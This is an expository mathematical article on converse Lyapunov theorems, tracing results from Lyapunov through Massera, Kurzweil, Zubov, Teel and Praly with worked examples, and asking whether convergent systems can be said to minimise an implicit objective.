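# Converse Lyapunov theorems, Conley's decomposition, and whether every convergent system has an objective

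## What a Lyapunov function is and what a converse theorem claims

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that depends on the state of a dynamical system, never rises as the system moves, and has its least value where the system settles. The standard example is the mechanical energy of a body slowed by friction. In his 1892 doctoral thesis, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov made finding such a function a general method for proving that a system is stable. A converse theorem states that if a system is stable, then it has a Lyapunov function, whether or not anyone can write it down.

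### States, flows and basins

Take a pendulum on a rigid rod, swinging in air. Its state at any moment consists of two numbers, the angle θ from the downward vertical and the angular velocity ω, and these two numbers fix its whole future. A differential equation gives the rate of change of the state at every state. In suitable units, with a positive number b for the strength of the friction, the pendulum obeys

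θ′ = ω,  ω′ = −sin θ − bω,

where the dash stands for the rate of change in time. The general form is x′ = f(x), with x for the list of numbers that make up the state.

The flow maps each state to the state the system reaches a given time later. Following it for a time s and then for a time t has the same effect as following it for s + t. Knowing the flow means having solved the equation, and for most equations nobody has a formula for the flow.

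An equilibrium is a state at which f is zero, so a system placed there stays there. The pendulum has two equilibria, hanging at rest and balancing upright at rest, and only the hanging one is an attractor. An attractor is a closed and bounded set of states that the flow maps onto itself, with a neighbourhood that the flow maps into itself and shrinks onto the set. An attractor can be larger than a point, such as the closed loop of states that a steadily ticking clock repeats, but a single equilibrium is enough for the basic theory. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. For the hanging pendulum, the basin contains every state except the upright balance and the states from which the pendulum converges to that balance.

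### Staying near and arriving

An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if for every positive distance ε there is a positive distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at all later times. Whether a motion is stable depends on which quantities are measured. Lyapunov's example is a body on a circular orbit around a centre that attracts it by the inverse-square law. The motion is stable with respect to the body's speed and its distance from the centre. It is unstable with respect to the body's rectangular coordinates, because a nudge slightly changes the period of the orbit, and after enough revolutions the body is on the opposite side of the centre from where it would have been.

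An equilibrium is attracting if all trajectories that start close enough to it converge to it. Asymptotic stability requires both stability and attraction, because neither implies the other. For example, the resting position of a frictionless hanging pendulum is stable but not attracting, since a small push makes the pendulum swing forever.

An equilibrium can also attract every trajectory without being stable. One example is a point moving around a circle according to θ′ = 1 − cos θ. Its speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so it always moves in the same direction and converges to θ = 0. But if it starts just past θ = 0, however close, it first has to travel nearly the whole circle, passing through the point farthest from the equilibrium.

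The same thing can happen in the plane. Espín Buendía and Jiménez Lopéz (2017), in *A topological classification of plane polynomial systems*, give what they believe to be the first explicit example with polynomial equations:

x′ = −((1 + x²)y + x³)⁵,  y′ = y²(y² + x³).

The origin can attract every trajectory and still be unstable, because some trajectories may come out of it in the distant past, make a loop and go back in. For flows in the plane with one equilibrium attracting everything, such loops are provably the only way for stability to fail. Sources use the vocabulary differently, so their definitions are worth checking. *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021), for instance, calls a system "globally stable" when all its trajectories tend to the equilibria, even if the only equilibrium is unstable.

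Kellett's survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) combines the two requirements into one inequality. The distance from the equilibrium at time t is at most β(r, t), where r is the distance at the start and β is a fixed function that tends to zero as r shrinks and as t grows. Trajectories that start near the equilibrium therefore stay near it and converge to it over time. No such β exists for the point on the circle, because trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium can still travel far from it.

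A Lyapunov function requires stability as well as attraction. Suppose a continuous function on the circle had its strict minimum at θ = 0 and never rose along trajectories. A trajectory starting just past θ = 0 would begin with a value barely above the minimum and later pass through θ = π, where the value is higher, which is a contradiction. *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) makes the general point that a set that attracts trajectories without being stable admits no Lyapunov function of this kind. A converse theorem must therefore assume more than convergence.

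### Lyapunov's two theorems

*Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability* (Hatvani, 2019) describes the study of stability before 1892 as a collection of results about particular mechanical systems, without an exact definition of stability. The most famous was Lagrange's theorem that a mechanical system that conserves energy is stable at a position where its potential energy has a minimum. Lagrange could prove only a special case, but Dirichlet found a short general proof using the conservation of energy. Lyapunov saw that this proof works for any differential equation that has an "energy-like" function.

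Lyapunov wanted to decide stability without solving the equations. In the preface to his thesis, which he revised for the French edition (Liapounoff (1907), *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement*, under the French spelling of his name), he objects that engineers and physicists usually dropped all but the linear terms and studied what was left. He points out that this replaces the problem with another one, and that nothing guarantees in advance that the two have the same answer.

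Lyapunov's direct method rests on two results, stated here for equations that do not depend explicitly on time and have their equilibrium at the origin. Let V be a smooth function of the state that is zero at the origin and positive at every other state nearby.

- If V never rises along trajectories near the origin, the origin is stable.
- If V falls strictly at every state near the origin other than the origin itself, the origin is asymptotically stable.

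One can tell whether V falls along trajectories without knowing the trajectories. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x) as the system passes through the state x. This rate, called the orbital derivative, is the dot product of the gradient of V and the system's velocity, which is given by the right-hand side of the equation. Its sign at each state can therefore be found by algebra. This is a large advantage, because stability is a claim about all future time, and no simulation of finite length can establish it.

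The first theorem has a short proof. On a small sphere of radius ε around the origin, V is positive and continuous, so it has a least value ℓ > 0. Since V is zero at the origin, some smaller ball around the origin contains only states with V below ℓ. V never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in this ball keeps V below ℓ and cannot reach the sphere.

For the second theorem, suppose that V levelled off at a positive value along some trajectory. The trajectory would then stay at least some fixed distance from the origin. Inside the sphere, at that distance or more, V falls at no less than some fixed rate, so it would eventually become negative, which is impossible. V therefore tends to zero, and the state tends to the origin, the only place where V is zero.

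Both theorems are local. The origin attracts every state if V strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin and grows without bound far from it. The second condition prevents trajectories from escaping to infinity while V decreases.

The pendulum's energy is E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ, and its orbital derivative is −bω². Energy never rises, so the first theorem gives stability. The second does not apply, because the energy momentarily stops falling whenever ω = 0, at the end of each swing. A later refinement, LaSalle's invariance principle, allows such pauses as long as no trajectory other than the equilibrium can remain where they occur, and a pendulum cannot stay at rest at the end of its swing. Alternatively, adding a small multiple of ω sin θ to the energy gives a function that falls strictly near the hanging position. The original energy is still useful because it stakes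 out part of the hanging position's basin more easily than the altered function does. The upright equilibrium has energy 2, so every state with energy below 2 lies in the basin, and this requires no knowledge of how the pendulum reaches the hanging position.

### A linear example by hand

*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) describes the direct method as the search for a "bowl-shaped" function over the space of states. Its first suggestion is half the squared distance to the equilibrium, the roundest bowl there is. A small linear system shows how that can go wrong. Let x′ = Ax with A = [[-1, 4], [0, -1]], which written out is

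x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂,  x₂′ = −x₂.

Both eigenvalues of A are −1, so every trajectory converges to the origin. At the state (1, 1), however, the velocity is (3, −1), so the squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², increases at the rate 2(1·3 + 1·(−1)) = 4. The second coordinate drives up the first faster than the first decays, so the system initially moves away from the origin.

A quadratic function with a better shape does the job. Write V(x) = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P. Along trajectories V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so one can choose the rate of fall first and then solve for P. Asking that V fall at a rate equal to the squared distance gives the Lyapunov equation

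AᵀP + PA = −I,

where I is the identity matrix. With p and r on the diagonal of P and q off it, this comes down to three ordinary equations: −2p = −1, 4p − 2q = 0 and 8q − 2r = −1. Hence p = 0.5, q = 1 and r = 4.5, so P = [[0.5, 1], [1, 4.5]] and

V(x) = 0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 4.5x₂² = 0.5(x₁ + 2x₂)² + 2.5x₂².

The last form shows that V is positive everywhere except at the origin. At (1, 1), V is 7 and is falling at rate 2. The solution starting from (1, 1) is x₁ = (1 + 4t)e^(−t), x₂ = e^(−t), so we can compare the two quantities over time.

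| Time | State | Squared distance | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | (1.82, 0.61) | 3.68 | 5.52 |
| 1 | (1.84, 0.37) | 3.52 | 3.65 |
| 2 | (1.22, 0.14) | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.05) | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The squared distance nearly doubles, then returns to its starting value after about 1.7 units of time. V decreases throughout. Its level curves are tilted ellipses, and the trajectory crosses them inwards even while moving away from the centre.

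For a linear system x′ = Ax and any positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx is positive at every x except zero), the equation AᵀP + PA = −Q has a positive definite solution P exactly when the origin is asymptotically stable. Kellett calls this the first converse theorem and traces it to section 20 of Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. Lyapunov argues there that when all trajectories converge to the origin, the equation has a solution, and the resulting V falls steadily along every trajectory that is not already at the origin. V also tends to zero, because the state does, so it must be positive everywhere except at the origin. Different choices of Q generally give different functions, so the V above is one of many for this system.

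### The converse question

Such algebra is not generally available for nonlinear systems, so it is less clear whether every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a strict Lyapunov function. If some had none, the direct method could not prove that they are asymptotically stable. In the 1950s, mathematicians proved that such a function does exist for a very wide class of equations.

A converse theorem shows that a Lyapunov function exists but usually gives no clue to finding one in practice, as *Lyapunov stability and uniqueness problems for Hamilton-Jacobi equations without monotonicity* (2025) observes. Hatvani calls this search the most difficult step of the method and quotes Yevgenii Barbashin, who wrote a monograph on it, as saying that success is "a mixture of fortune and art". Kellett values converse theorems because they settle which kinds of stability a Lyapunov function can always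 establish and give numerical methods a standard to meet.

Converse theorems can also be read more philosophically. Some systems do minimize a function. Lyapunov's first worked example for his theorems is a system whose velocity is the gradient of a function, so it always moves in the direction in which the function increases fastest. The same system follows the steepest descent of the negative of that function, which is how one would design a procedure for finding a minimum. If every asymptotically stable system has a function that decreases as the system approaches equilibrium, one might say that all of them are doing something similar, and call the function the system's implicit objective.

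The linear example makes it less obvious that the system is minimizing V. At (1, 1), the direction of steepest descent of V is (−3, −11), while the system moves along (3, −1), at an angle of about 87 degrees to it. V therefore decreases only slightly, and most of the motion is along the contour. V also does not appear in the system's equations; it was calculated from a freely chosen Q. However, a procedure can reach a minimum without following the steepest descent, and an objective can correctly describe where a system ends up without appearing in its equations. A converse theorem provides only the existence of V, which does not yet settle whether every convergent system is minimizing something or merely has a function that decreases as it moves.

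## From Lyapunov to Massera and Kurzweil: a function for every asymptotically stable equilibrium (1892–1956)

Lyapunov proved the converse for linear systems in 1892 by solving a matrix equation. For nonlinear systems, nobody had a general converse theorem for another 45 years. According to Kurzweil's *Об обращении второй теоремы Ляпунова об устойчивости движения* ("On the converse of Lyapunov's second theorem on the stability of motion", 1956), mathematicians in Kazan took up the question around 1930, and Konstantin Persidskii soon settled the case of mere stability. The Uruguayan mathematician José Luis Massera proved the first converse theorem for asymptotic stability in *On Liapounoff's conditions of stability* (1949). Later theorems needed weaker assumptions about f, the right-hand side of the equation, which may also depend on time.

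| Year | Author | Stability assumed | Assumptions about f | Function obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1892 | Lyapunov | asymptotic | linear, constant coefficients | quadratic, falls strictly |
| 1937 | Persidskii | stability only | continuous partial derivatives | never rises, may depend on time |
| 1949 | Massera | asymptotic | continuous partial derivatives; constant or periodic in time | falls strictly, continuously differentiable |
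| 1954 | Malkin | asymptotic, uniformly in the starting time | continuous and bounded partial derivatives | falls strictly |
| 1956 | Massera | as for Malkin | continuous, with one solution from each state | falls strictly, derivatives of all orders |
| 1956 | Kurzweil | as for Malkin | continuous only | falls strictly, derivatives of all orders |

### Persidskii's function and why it needs a clock

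Persidskii's function V(x, t) is the smallest distance from the equilibrium that the trajectory passing through x at time t has reached since a fixed starting time. V never rises along a trajectory, because the minimum is taken over a longer stretch as time passes. Stability makes V positive away from the equilibrium, because a trajectory that had once come extremely close to the equilibrium could not be far from it now.

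This V depends on time as well as on the state. Kellett notes that this is sometimes unavoidable, even when f does not depend on time. For example, let

x′ = x³ sin²(π/x), with x′ = 0 at x = 0.

The points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all equilibria. A state between 1/(n+1) and 1/n moves outward and converges to 1/n without passing it, and the negative side mirrors this. A trajectory that starts within 1/n of the origin therefore stays within 1/n of it, so the origin is stable.

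Suppose that a continuous function V of the state alone is zero at the origin and never rises along trajectories. A trajectory that starts just above 1/(n+1) converges to 1/n, so V(1/n) is at most V(1/(n+1)). Repeating this argument for points ever closer to the origin shows that V(1/n) is at most zero, so V cannot be a Lyapunov function. Stability alone therefore does not guarantee a Lyapunov function that depends only on the state, but asymptotic stability does.

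### Massera's integral

Massera used the trajectory's future instead. Write φ(t, x) for the state that the system reaches from x after a time t. Choose a weight a(s), a continuous function that is zero at s = 0 and increases with s, and define

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ a(|φ(t, x)|) dt.

V(x) is the integral, over all future time, of a function of the system's distance from the equilibrium when it starts at x.

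It is easy to see that V falls. After a time s the system is at φ(s, x), and its future from there is the original future without the first s units of time. Therefore

V(φ(s, x)) = V(x) − ∫₀^s a(|φ(t, x)|) dt.

Dividing the change by s and letting s shrink to zero gives the orbital derivative, −a(|x|), which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The argument uses almost nothing about f beyond the fact that flowing for time s and then for time t is the same as flowing for time s + t.

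The difficulty is that the integral may be infinite. Asymptotic stability makes the distance tend to zero, but it may do so slowly. Take x′ = −x³, whose solution from x is

φ(t, x) = x / √(1 + 2x²t).

With a(s) = s², the integral up to time T is ½ ln(1 + 2x²T), which grows without bound as T increases, so V is infinite at every state except the origin. With a(s) = s⁴, the integral is

∫₀^∞ x⁴ / (1 + 2x²t)² dt = x²/2.

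The orbital derivative of x²/2 is x · (−x³) = −x⁴, as required. More generally, the weight s^p gives |x|^(p−2)/(p−2) for p > 2, and the integral diverges otherwise.

A finite V may not be smooth. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) set p = 5/2 in this equation and obtain V = 2√|x|, which is infinitely steep at the origin.

For an asymptotically stable linear system, the integral of squared distance from the equilibrium over all future time is always finite, because the distance decays exponentially. The integral equals the quadratic function given by Lyapunov's matrix equation with Q equal to the identity. In the previous section's linear example, we found that V was 7 at the state (1, 1) without using the future trajectory. Integrating the squared distance along that trajectory also gives 7.

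### Massera's lemma

For a nonlinear system one usually has no formula for the solutions, so one cannot find a suitable weight by trying powers. Massera's lemma supplies a weight for any rate of convergence. Let g(t) be a continuous function that decreases to zero and bounds the distance at time t for every trajectory starting within some radius of the equilibrium. Let h(t) be any positive, continuous function that never decreases. The lemma states that there is a weight a, with both a and its derivative a′ increasing from zero, such that the two integrals

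∫₀^∞ a(u(t)) dt and ∫₀^∞ a′(u(t)) h(t) dt

stay below fixed constants for every continuous u(t) between 0 and g(t).

The bound on the first integral makes V finite, and the bound on the second makes it differentiable. The slope of V depends on how the future distances change when the starting state moves slightly, and neighbouring trajectories may drift apart. If L bounds the rate at which f varies with the state, two trajectories separate no faster than e^(Lt). With h(t) = e^(Lt), the lemma ensures that a′ is small enough to offset this separation.

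A weight for this h can be written down directly. Let T(s) be the time at which g has fallen to s, and set

a′(s) = e^(−(L+1)T(s)), with a(0) = 0.

At time t the distance is at most g(t), so a′ is at most e^(−(L+1)t). The product of a′ and e^(Lt) is then at most e^(−t), whose integral from t = 0 to infinity is 1. Since a′ is increasing, a(s) is at most s · a′(s), so a also decays exponentially along every trajectory and its integral is finite.

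The resulting weight can be extremely small. For x′ = −x³ and starting distances up to 1, one can take g(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t) and L = 3, which gives T(s) = (1/s² − 1)/2. At a distance of 0.1, T is 49.5 and a′ is about 10⁻⁸⁶. The weight s⁴ works equally well here, but seeing that requires knowing the solutions, while the lemma requires only a bound on them.

Massera's construction became the model for most later proofs. Kellett credits Evgenii Barbashin with a different proof from around the same time, which gives a Lyapunov function as smooth as f. *Intrinsic Construction of Lyapunov Functions on Riemannian Manifold* (2020) uses Massera's integral on curved spaces, with distance measured within the space.

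### Malkin and the starting time

When f depends on time, asymptotic stability is no longer enough. The equation x′ = −x/(1 + t) has the solution

x(t) = x₀(1 + t₀)/(1 + t)

if it starts from x₀ at time t₀. Every solution tends to zero, and none ever moves away from zero. However, halving the distance takes a time 1 + t₀, so a trajectory that starts later converges more slowly. No single bound g works for every starting time, and Massera's lemma has nothing to start from.

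Ioel Malkin realised in 1954 that the converse theorem should assume uniform asymptotic stability, not just asymptotic stability. For equations that depend on time, Lyapunov's second theorem requires V to lie between two fixed functions of the state and to fall at no less than a fixed rate at each state. These conditions imply more than Lyapunov had claimed. They make the stability uniform, meaning that trajectories converge at a rate that does not depend on when they start. So no such V exists for x′ = −x/(1 + t), whose equilibrium is asymptotically stable but not uniformly so.

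Malkin then proved the converse for uniform asymptotic stability, using Massera's integral and assuming that the partial derivatives of f are continuous and bounded. If f is constant or periodic in time, asymptotic stability is always uniform, so Massera had not needed to assume uniformity in 1949.

Kurzweil shows why the bound on the derivatives matters. Without it, trajectories starting at distance 1 could approach the equilibrium faster and faster the later they start. The integral along them would then tend to zero, so V would have no positive lower bound at distance 1 and would not satisfy Lyapunov's conditions, however well the system converges.

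### Kurzweil and Massera in 1956

Lyapunov's theorems hold when f is merely continuous, so the natural goal was a converse theorem with the same assumption. Kurzweil submitted his proof on 6 July 1955 and Massera his on 30 August. Kurzweil noted in a footnote that, while preparing his paper for print, he learned from a letter that Massera had independently solved a similar problem. Both obtained a Lyapunov function with derivatives of all orders.

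If f is only continuous, a single state can have several futures. Massera excluded this possibility, which made his proof much shorter. Kurzweil allowed it. The following system is an example:

x₁′ = −x₁,  x₂′ = −x₂ + |x₁| · x₂^(1/3).

The right-hand side is continuous, but the cube root is infinitely steep at zero. A solution starting at (1, 0) can stay on the line x₂ = 0 forever or leave it at any moment in either direction. Every solution converges to the origin. With squared distance as the weight, the total is 1/2 for the solution that stays on the line and 1/2 + 1/21, about 0.548, for a solution that leaves immediately, so Massera's formula no longer assigns a single number to (1, 0).

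Kurzweil's answer, as Kellett presents it, is to take the supremum over all solutions φ that start at x:

V(x) = sup ∫₀^∞ a(|φ(t)|) dt.

In the example this gives V(1, 0) = 1/2 + 1/21. V falls along every solution. If the system follows a solution from x to y, any future from y, joined to the stretch already travelled, is a possible future from x, so V(y), the largest total from y, plus the charge for that stretch is at most V(x). Using the smallest total instead would not work, because it is 1/2 at (1, 0) but would jump to nearly 0.548 as soon as the system left the line.

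The proof in Kurzweil's paper uses an even larger family of curves, including some that only approximately satisfy the equation. The proof limits their total departure from f, weighted by where it occurs. A curve from one state can then make a short detour to join a curve from a neighbouring state, so the values of V at the two states cannot differ much. This gives V a bounded slope near every state other than the equilibrium, which Kurzweil describes as the hardest part of the proof.

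The last step is to make V smooth. The basic idea is to replace its value at each state with a weighted average over a small neighbourhood. This average has derivatives of all orders, but it must also still fall along trajectories. Its rate of change at x combines the slopes of V at neighbouring states with the velocity at x, instead of the velocities at those states. These velocities are almost equal because f is continuous, and the slope of V is bounded, so the resulting error is small. Away from the equilibrium, V falls at a definite rate, so a small enough neighbourhood keeps the error below that rate. The neighbourhoods have to shrink towards the equilibrium, where the rate of fall tends to zero.

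According to *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (2023), Massera's construction works only on a bounded region but gives a bound on the gradient of V, which is useful for studying perturbations. Kurzweil's construction works on the whole space if the equilibrium attracts every state. Kurzweil also used his function to prove that the basin of every asymptotically stable equilibrium can be smoothly deformed into a ball.

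Stability alone does not guarantee a continuous Lyapunov function. In the sequel, *Об обращении теоремы Ляпунова об устойчивости и теоремы Персидского о равномерной устойчивости*, Kurzweil and Vrkoč (1957) give a counterexample with a continuous right-hand side. They show that such a function exists exactly when the equilibrium has a nested sequence of neighbourhoods, possibly changing with time, that shrink to it and that no solution leaves. If each initial state has only one solution, these neighbourhoods always exist, and the function can be made smooth.

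### Zubov's equation and the edge of the basin

Most of these theorems covered only states near the equilibrium. Vladimir Zubov, in work published in 1954 and 1955, looked for a function on the largest possible set, the whole basin of attraction. Massera's integral already contains the information needed to find this basin. If the weight stays above some positive number away from the equilibrium, the integral is infinite for every trajectory that does not converge. It also tends to infinity as the starting state approaches the edge of the basin, because trajectories that start nearer the edge take longer to get close to the equilibrium, and this time grows without bound.

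An infinite value is inconvenient to work with, so one can compress the scale by setting

W(x) = 1 − e^(−V(x)).

W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the basin, and tends to 1 at its edge. Since V falls at the rate a(|x|), the chain rule gives

∇W(x)·f(x) = −a(|x|)(1 − W(x)).

This is a form of Zubov's equation. By Zubov's theorem, an open set containing the equilibrium is the equilibrium's basin exactly when, for some positive definite weight, a continuous function W with these properties exists on the set. Kellett's version has an additional factor √(1 + |f(x)|²), which in effect slows the system so that its speed never exceeds 1. Trajectories then follow the same paths but cannot escape to infinity in finite time.

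For example, x′ = −x + x³ has a stable equilibrium at 0 and unstable equilibria at −1 and 1, so the basin of 0 is the interval (−1, 1). With the weight a(s) = 2s², the solution is W(x) = x², because the left-hand side is then 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which equals the right-hand side. W equals 1 only at −1 and 1, the ends of the basin.

An ordinary Lyapunov function usually identifies only part of the basin, as the pendulum's energy did. Zubov's function identifies all of it, but must satisfy an equation rather than just an inequality. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* (2025) notes that closed-form solutions are known for only a limited number of systems. If f has a power series, Zubov's method with a quadratic weight gives W as an infinite series, which one can truncate.

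Cutting off the series loses the exact edge. In the example above, the weight s² in place of 2s² gives

W(x) = 1 − √(1 − x²) = x²/2 + x⁴/8 + …

The first term alone is 1/2 at the edge of the basin and does not reach 1 until x = √2, well outside it. The truncated function still decreases along trajectories inside the basin, so it is a valid Lyapunov function there, but one has to check separately how far out this holds.

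Researchers still use Zubov's equation to find basins. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (2025) adapts it to systems that must also avoid unsafe states, by requiring W to equal 1 at the edge of the safe region.

### The function as accumulated future cost

Massera's formula gives a Lyapunov function for every asymptotically stable equilibrium, but evaluating it requires knowing the trajectories, and Lyapunov's method was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

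The formula can still guide a numerical search. In *Computation of continuous and piecewise affine Lyapunov functions by numerical approximations* (2014), Björnsson, Giesl and colleagues simulate trajectories from the corners of a grid of triangles, integrate the distance over a finite time, and interpolate between the corners. They then test whether the resulting function decreases on each triangle, and repeat the process with a finer grid and a longer integration time at each attempt. For a linear system, the function decreases on 91.75% of the triangles at the first attempt and on 99.996% at the sixth. For a system that spirals inwards with its distance r obeying r′ = −2r³, it decreases on about 95% of the 819,200 triangles at the sixth attempt. This system has the same kind of slow convergence that made the integral diverge for x′ = −x³.

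Massera's V is also a value function in the sense of control theory. The value function of a rule for choosing actions gives the total future cost from each state if the system follows that rule. For V, the rule is the system's own equation and the cost per unit of time is a(|x|). *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions and Domains of Attraction* uses this connection, characterising Lyapunov functions and the value functions of optimal control as solutions of closely related equations. Optimal control compares the costs of different actions to find the lowest, whereas Massera's integral only adds up the cost of what the system does anyway.

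Any smooth strict Lyapunov function V that is zero at the equilibrium can also be interpreted as an accumulated cost, even if it was found without an integral. Let the cost rate be c(x) = −∇V(x)·f(x), the rate at which V falls at x. Along a trajectory that starts at x in the basin, V falls from V(x) to zero, so V(x) equals the integral of c over the whole future. The same holds for the pendulum's energy, although it is not strict. If the pendulum comes to rest hanging down, its current energy equals all the energy that friction has yet to remove.

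Massera's construction obtains V by integrating a function g(s) along each trajectory, where s is the distance from equilibrium. For the pendulum, the integrand corresponds to a physical loss of energy, but here the mathematician chooses g so that the integral converges. Different choices can give different Lyapunov functions for the same system. For x′ = −x³, g(s) = s⁴ gives V = x²/2, and g(s) = s⁶ gives V = x⁴/4.

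## Smooth functions and robust convergence (1957–2004)

By 1956, the converse theorem covered a single equilibrium of an equation whose right-hand side is known exactly. But many systems converge to a set larger than a single point, and most are subject to disturbances that no equation specifies. Over the next half-century, mathematicians extended the theorem to both cases. They also found that a smooth Lyapunov function exists exactly when convergence persists under small changes to the dynamics.

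### From a point to a closed set

Kellett gives an example of a system that never comes to rest:

x₁′ = x₂ + (1 − r²)x₁,  x₂′ = −x₁ + (1 − r²)x₂,

where r is the distance from the origin. It follows that r′ = r(1 − r²), so every trajectory that starts away from the origin spirals onto the circle r = 1 and keeps going round it. The attractor is the circle, and its basin is the plane without the origin. One Lyapunov function for it is

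V = (r − 1/r)².

V is zero on the circle, positive elsewhere, and tends to infinity as r approaches 0 or infinity. Its orbital derivative, −2(1 + r²)V, is negative everywhere off the circle. V is constant on the circle, so it gives no information about the speed or direction of motion around it.

Unbounded sets arise when time becomes part of the state. Adding a coordinate p with p′ = 1 to a time-dependent equation turns the equilibrium x = 0 into the line x = 0 in the (x, p) plane. An unknown constant parameter can become a coordinate in the same way, with p′ = 0. In the 1960s, Hoppensteadt obtained a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function for equations with such parameters. Wilson then proved that every uniformly asymptotically stable closed set, bounded or not, has a Lyapunov function with derivatives of all orders.

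Wilson's theorem requires uniformity because convergence to an unbounded set can get slower further along the set, as it does along the line x = 0 in the earlier example x′ = −x/(1 + t). This cannot happen on a closed and bounded set, which does not extend indefinitely.

### One bound for stability and speed

These theorems usually state their stability assumption as a KL bound, which is the inequality from the first section with distance to a set A in place of distance to a point:

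|φ(t, x)|_A ≤ β(|x|_A, t).

Here |x|_A is the distance from x to A. As before, β(r, t) never decreases with r, never increases with t, and tends to zero as r shrinks to zero or as t grows without bound.

The bound implies stability and convergence, and it also limits how long convergence can take. For any r and ε, there is a single time after which every trajectory that started within r of A stays closer to A than ε. Conversely, Teel and Praly (2000), in *A smooth Lyapunov function from a class-KL estimate involving two positive semidefinite functions*, show that uniform stability, boundedness and uniform attraction together guarantee that such a β exists. If A is compact (closed and bounded), ordinary stability and attraction are enough, and the bound holds on the whole basin, provided distance is measured so that it tends to infinity at the basin's edge.

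For x′ = −x³, the solution itself gives the bound β(r, t) = r/√(1 + 2r²t), which decays much more slowly than an exponential. A lemma by Eduardo Sontag, which extends part of Massera's lemma to all distances, shows that this hardly matters. For every β and every λ > 0 there are increasing, unbounded functions α₁ and α₂, both zero at zero, such that

α₁(β(r, t)) ≤ α₂(r)e^(−λt).

In other words, one can always relabel distances so that convergence looks exponential. In the cubic example, the relabelling e^(−1/s²) turns β(r, t) into exactly e^(−1/r²)e^(−2t). This relabelling is bounded, but multiplying it by s makes it unbounded and keeps the inequality. So V(x) = e^(−1/x²) falls at the rate 2V, even though the state approaches zero only like 1/√t. The speed at which a Lyapunov function falls therefore does not by itself show how fast the system converges.

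### Disturbances and several possible motions

A differential inclusion, written x′ ∈ F(x), assigns to each state a set F(x) of permitted velocities instead of a single one. A solution is any curve whose velocity is permitted at almost every time. An equation with an unknown disturbance, x′ = f(x, d(t)), becomes an inclusion if F(x) is the set of velocities f(x, d) for all possible values of d. Inclusions also handle velocities that jump. For example, x might move towards zero at speed 1 from either side, with F(0) the whole interval from −1 to 1. The only solution from zero stays there, because the only permitted velocity at any other point is towards zero.

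Lin, Sontag and Wang proved a converse theorem for disturbances in 1996. Their assumptions, as Teel and Praly report them, are:

- The disturbance takes values in a compact set, and may vary in time in any measurable way.
- f is continuous, and near each state the rate at which it varies with x has a bound that holds for all disturbances.
- One KL bound for the distance to a closed set A holds for every starting state and every disturbance.
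- Either A is compact or all solutions extend indefinitely into the past.

Under these assumptions, a single smooth function V decreases along trajectories outside A, whatever the disturbance. Teel and Praly later showed that the last assumption is unnecessary.

The third assumption is much stronger than convergence under each constant disturbance. For instance, a disturbance could switch between the matrix A = [[-1, 4], [0, -1]] from the linear example and its transpose. Each matrix alone makes every trajectory converge to the origin. But fast switching approximates the average of the two, [[-1, 2], [2, -1]], which has an eigenvalue of 1, so trajectories along the diagonal grow like e^t. So no function can decrease along the trajectories of both matrices.

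Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern dropped the requirement of a bounded rate of variation in 1998. They assumed that each F(x) is nonempty, compact and convex, and that F is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the velocities permitted at states close enough to x are all close to velocities permitted at x. In the form given by Schönlein (2018), in *Asymptotic Stability and Smooth Lyapunov Functions for a Class of Abstract Dynamical Systems*, the theorem is that the origin is stable and attracts every solution if and only if there are smooth functions V and W, positive except at the origin, such that V grows without bound far away and

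max over v in F(x) of ∇V(x)·v ≤ −W(x)

at every x other than the origin.

Upper semicontinuity is sufficient but not necessary. In Schönlein's example, fluid flows into a tank at rate α and can drain at rate α + 1. The level x falls at rate 1 until the tank is empty, then stays at zero. The velocity −1 is permitted at every positive level but not at zero, so F is not upper semicontinuous. V = x² is still a smooth Lyapunov function, since it falls at rate 2x.

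These results concern systems in which every solution converges. When a controller chooses the velocity, it may be enough for some solution to converge, and then a smooth Lyapunov function may not exist. In Kellett's example, a point in the plane can move in any direction at speed up to 1, and its target is the unit circle, which it can reach from anywhere. A smooth Lyapunov function V would be zero on the circle and positive inside it, and at every point inside, some choice of velocity would have to make V decrease at a positive rate. But V would have a maximum somewhere inside the circle, where its gradient is zero, so no velocity there could make it decrease at a positive rate.

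### Why smoothness gives a margin of safety

Teel and Praly's main theorem explains what the different assumptions have in common. Suppose that F satisfies the conditions of Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern. Enlarge it by also permitting the velocities from all states within a distance δ(x) of x, altering each by up to δ(x), and filling in the set to make it convex. Call convergence robust if, for some continuous δ that is positive everywhere off the target, a KL bound still holds for the enlarged inclusion. Then convergence is robust if and only if every solution of the original inclusion continues for all future time and there is a smooth V, bounded above and below by functions of the distance to the target, with

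max over v in F(x) of ∇V(x)·v ≤ −V(x).

Deriving robustness from V is easier than the converse. If an error e is added to the velocity, V changes at a rate of at most −V + |∇V||e|. As long as |e| is at most V/(2|∇V|), V still falls at a rate of at least V/2. This margin is positive everywhere off the target because the gradient of a smooth function is finite. Small errors in the state at which the velocity is evaluated are also harmless, because nearby states permit only nearby velocities.

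The margin for error shrinks to zero at the target. For x′ = −x³ and V = e^(−1/x²), V still decreases at a rate of at least V if the error is no more than |x|³/2. At distance 0.1, this allows an error of 0.0005. A constant push of 0.001 shifts the equilibrium to 0.1, so the system still converges, but to a different point. Robustness in Teel and Praly's sense does not rule this out.

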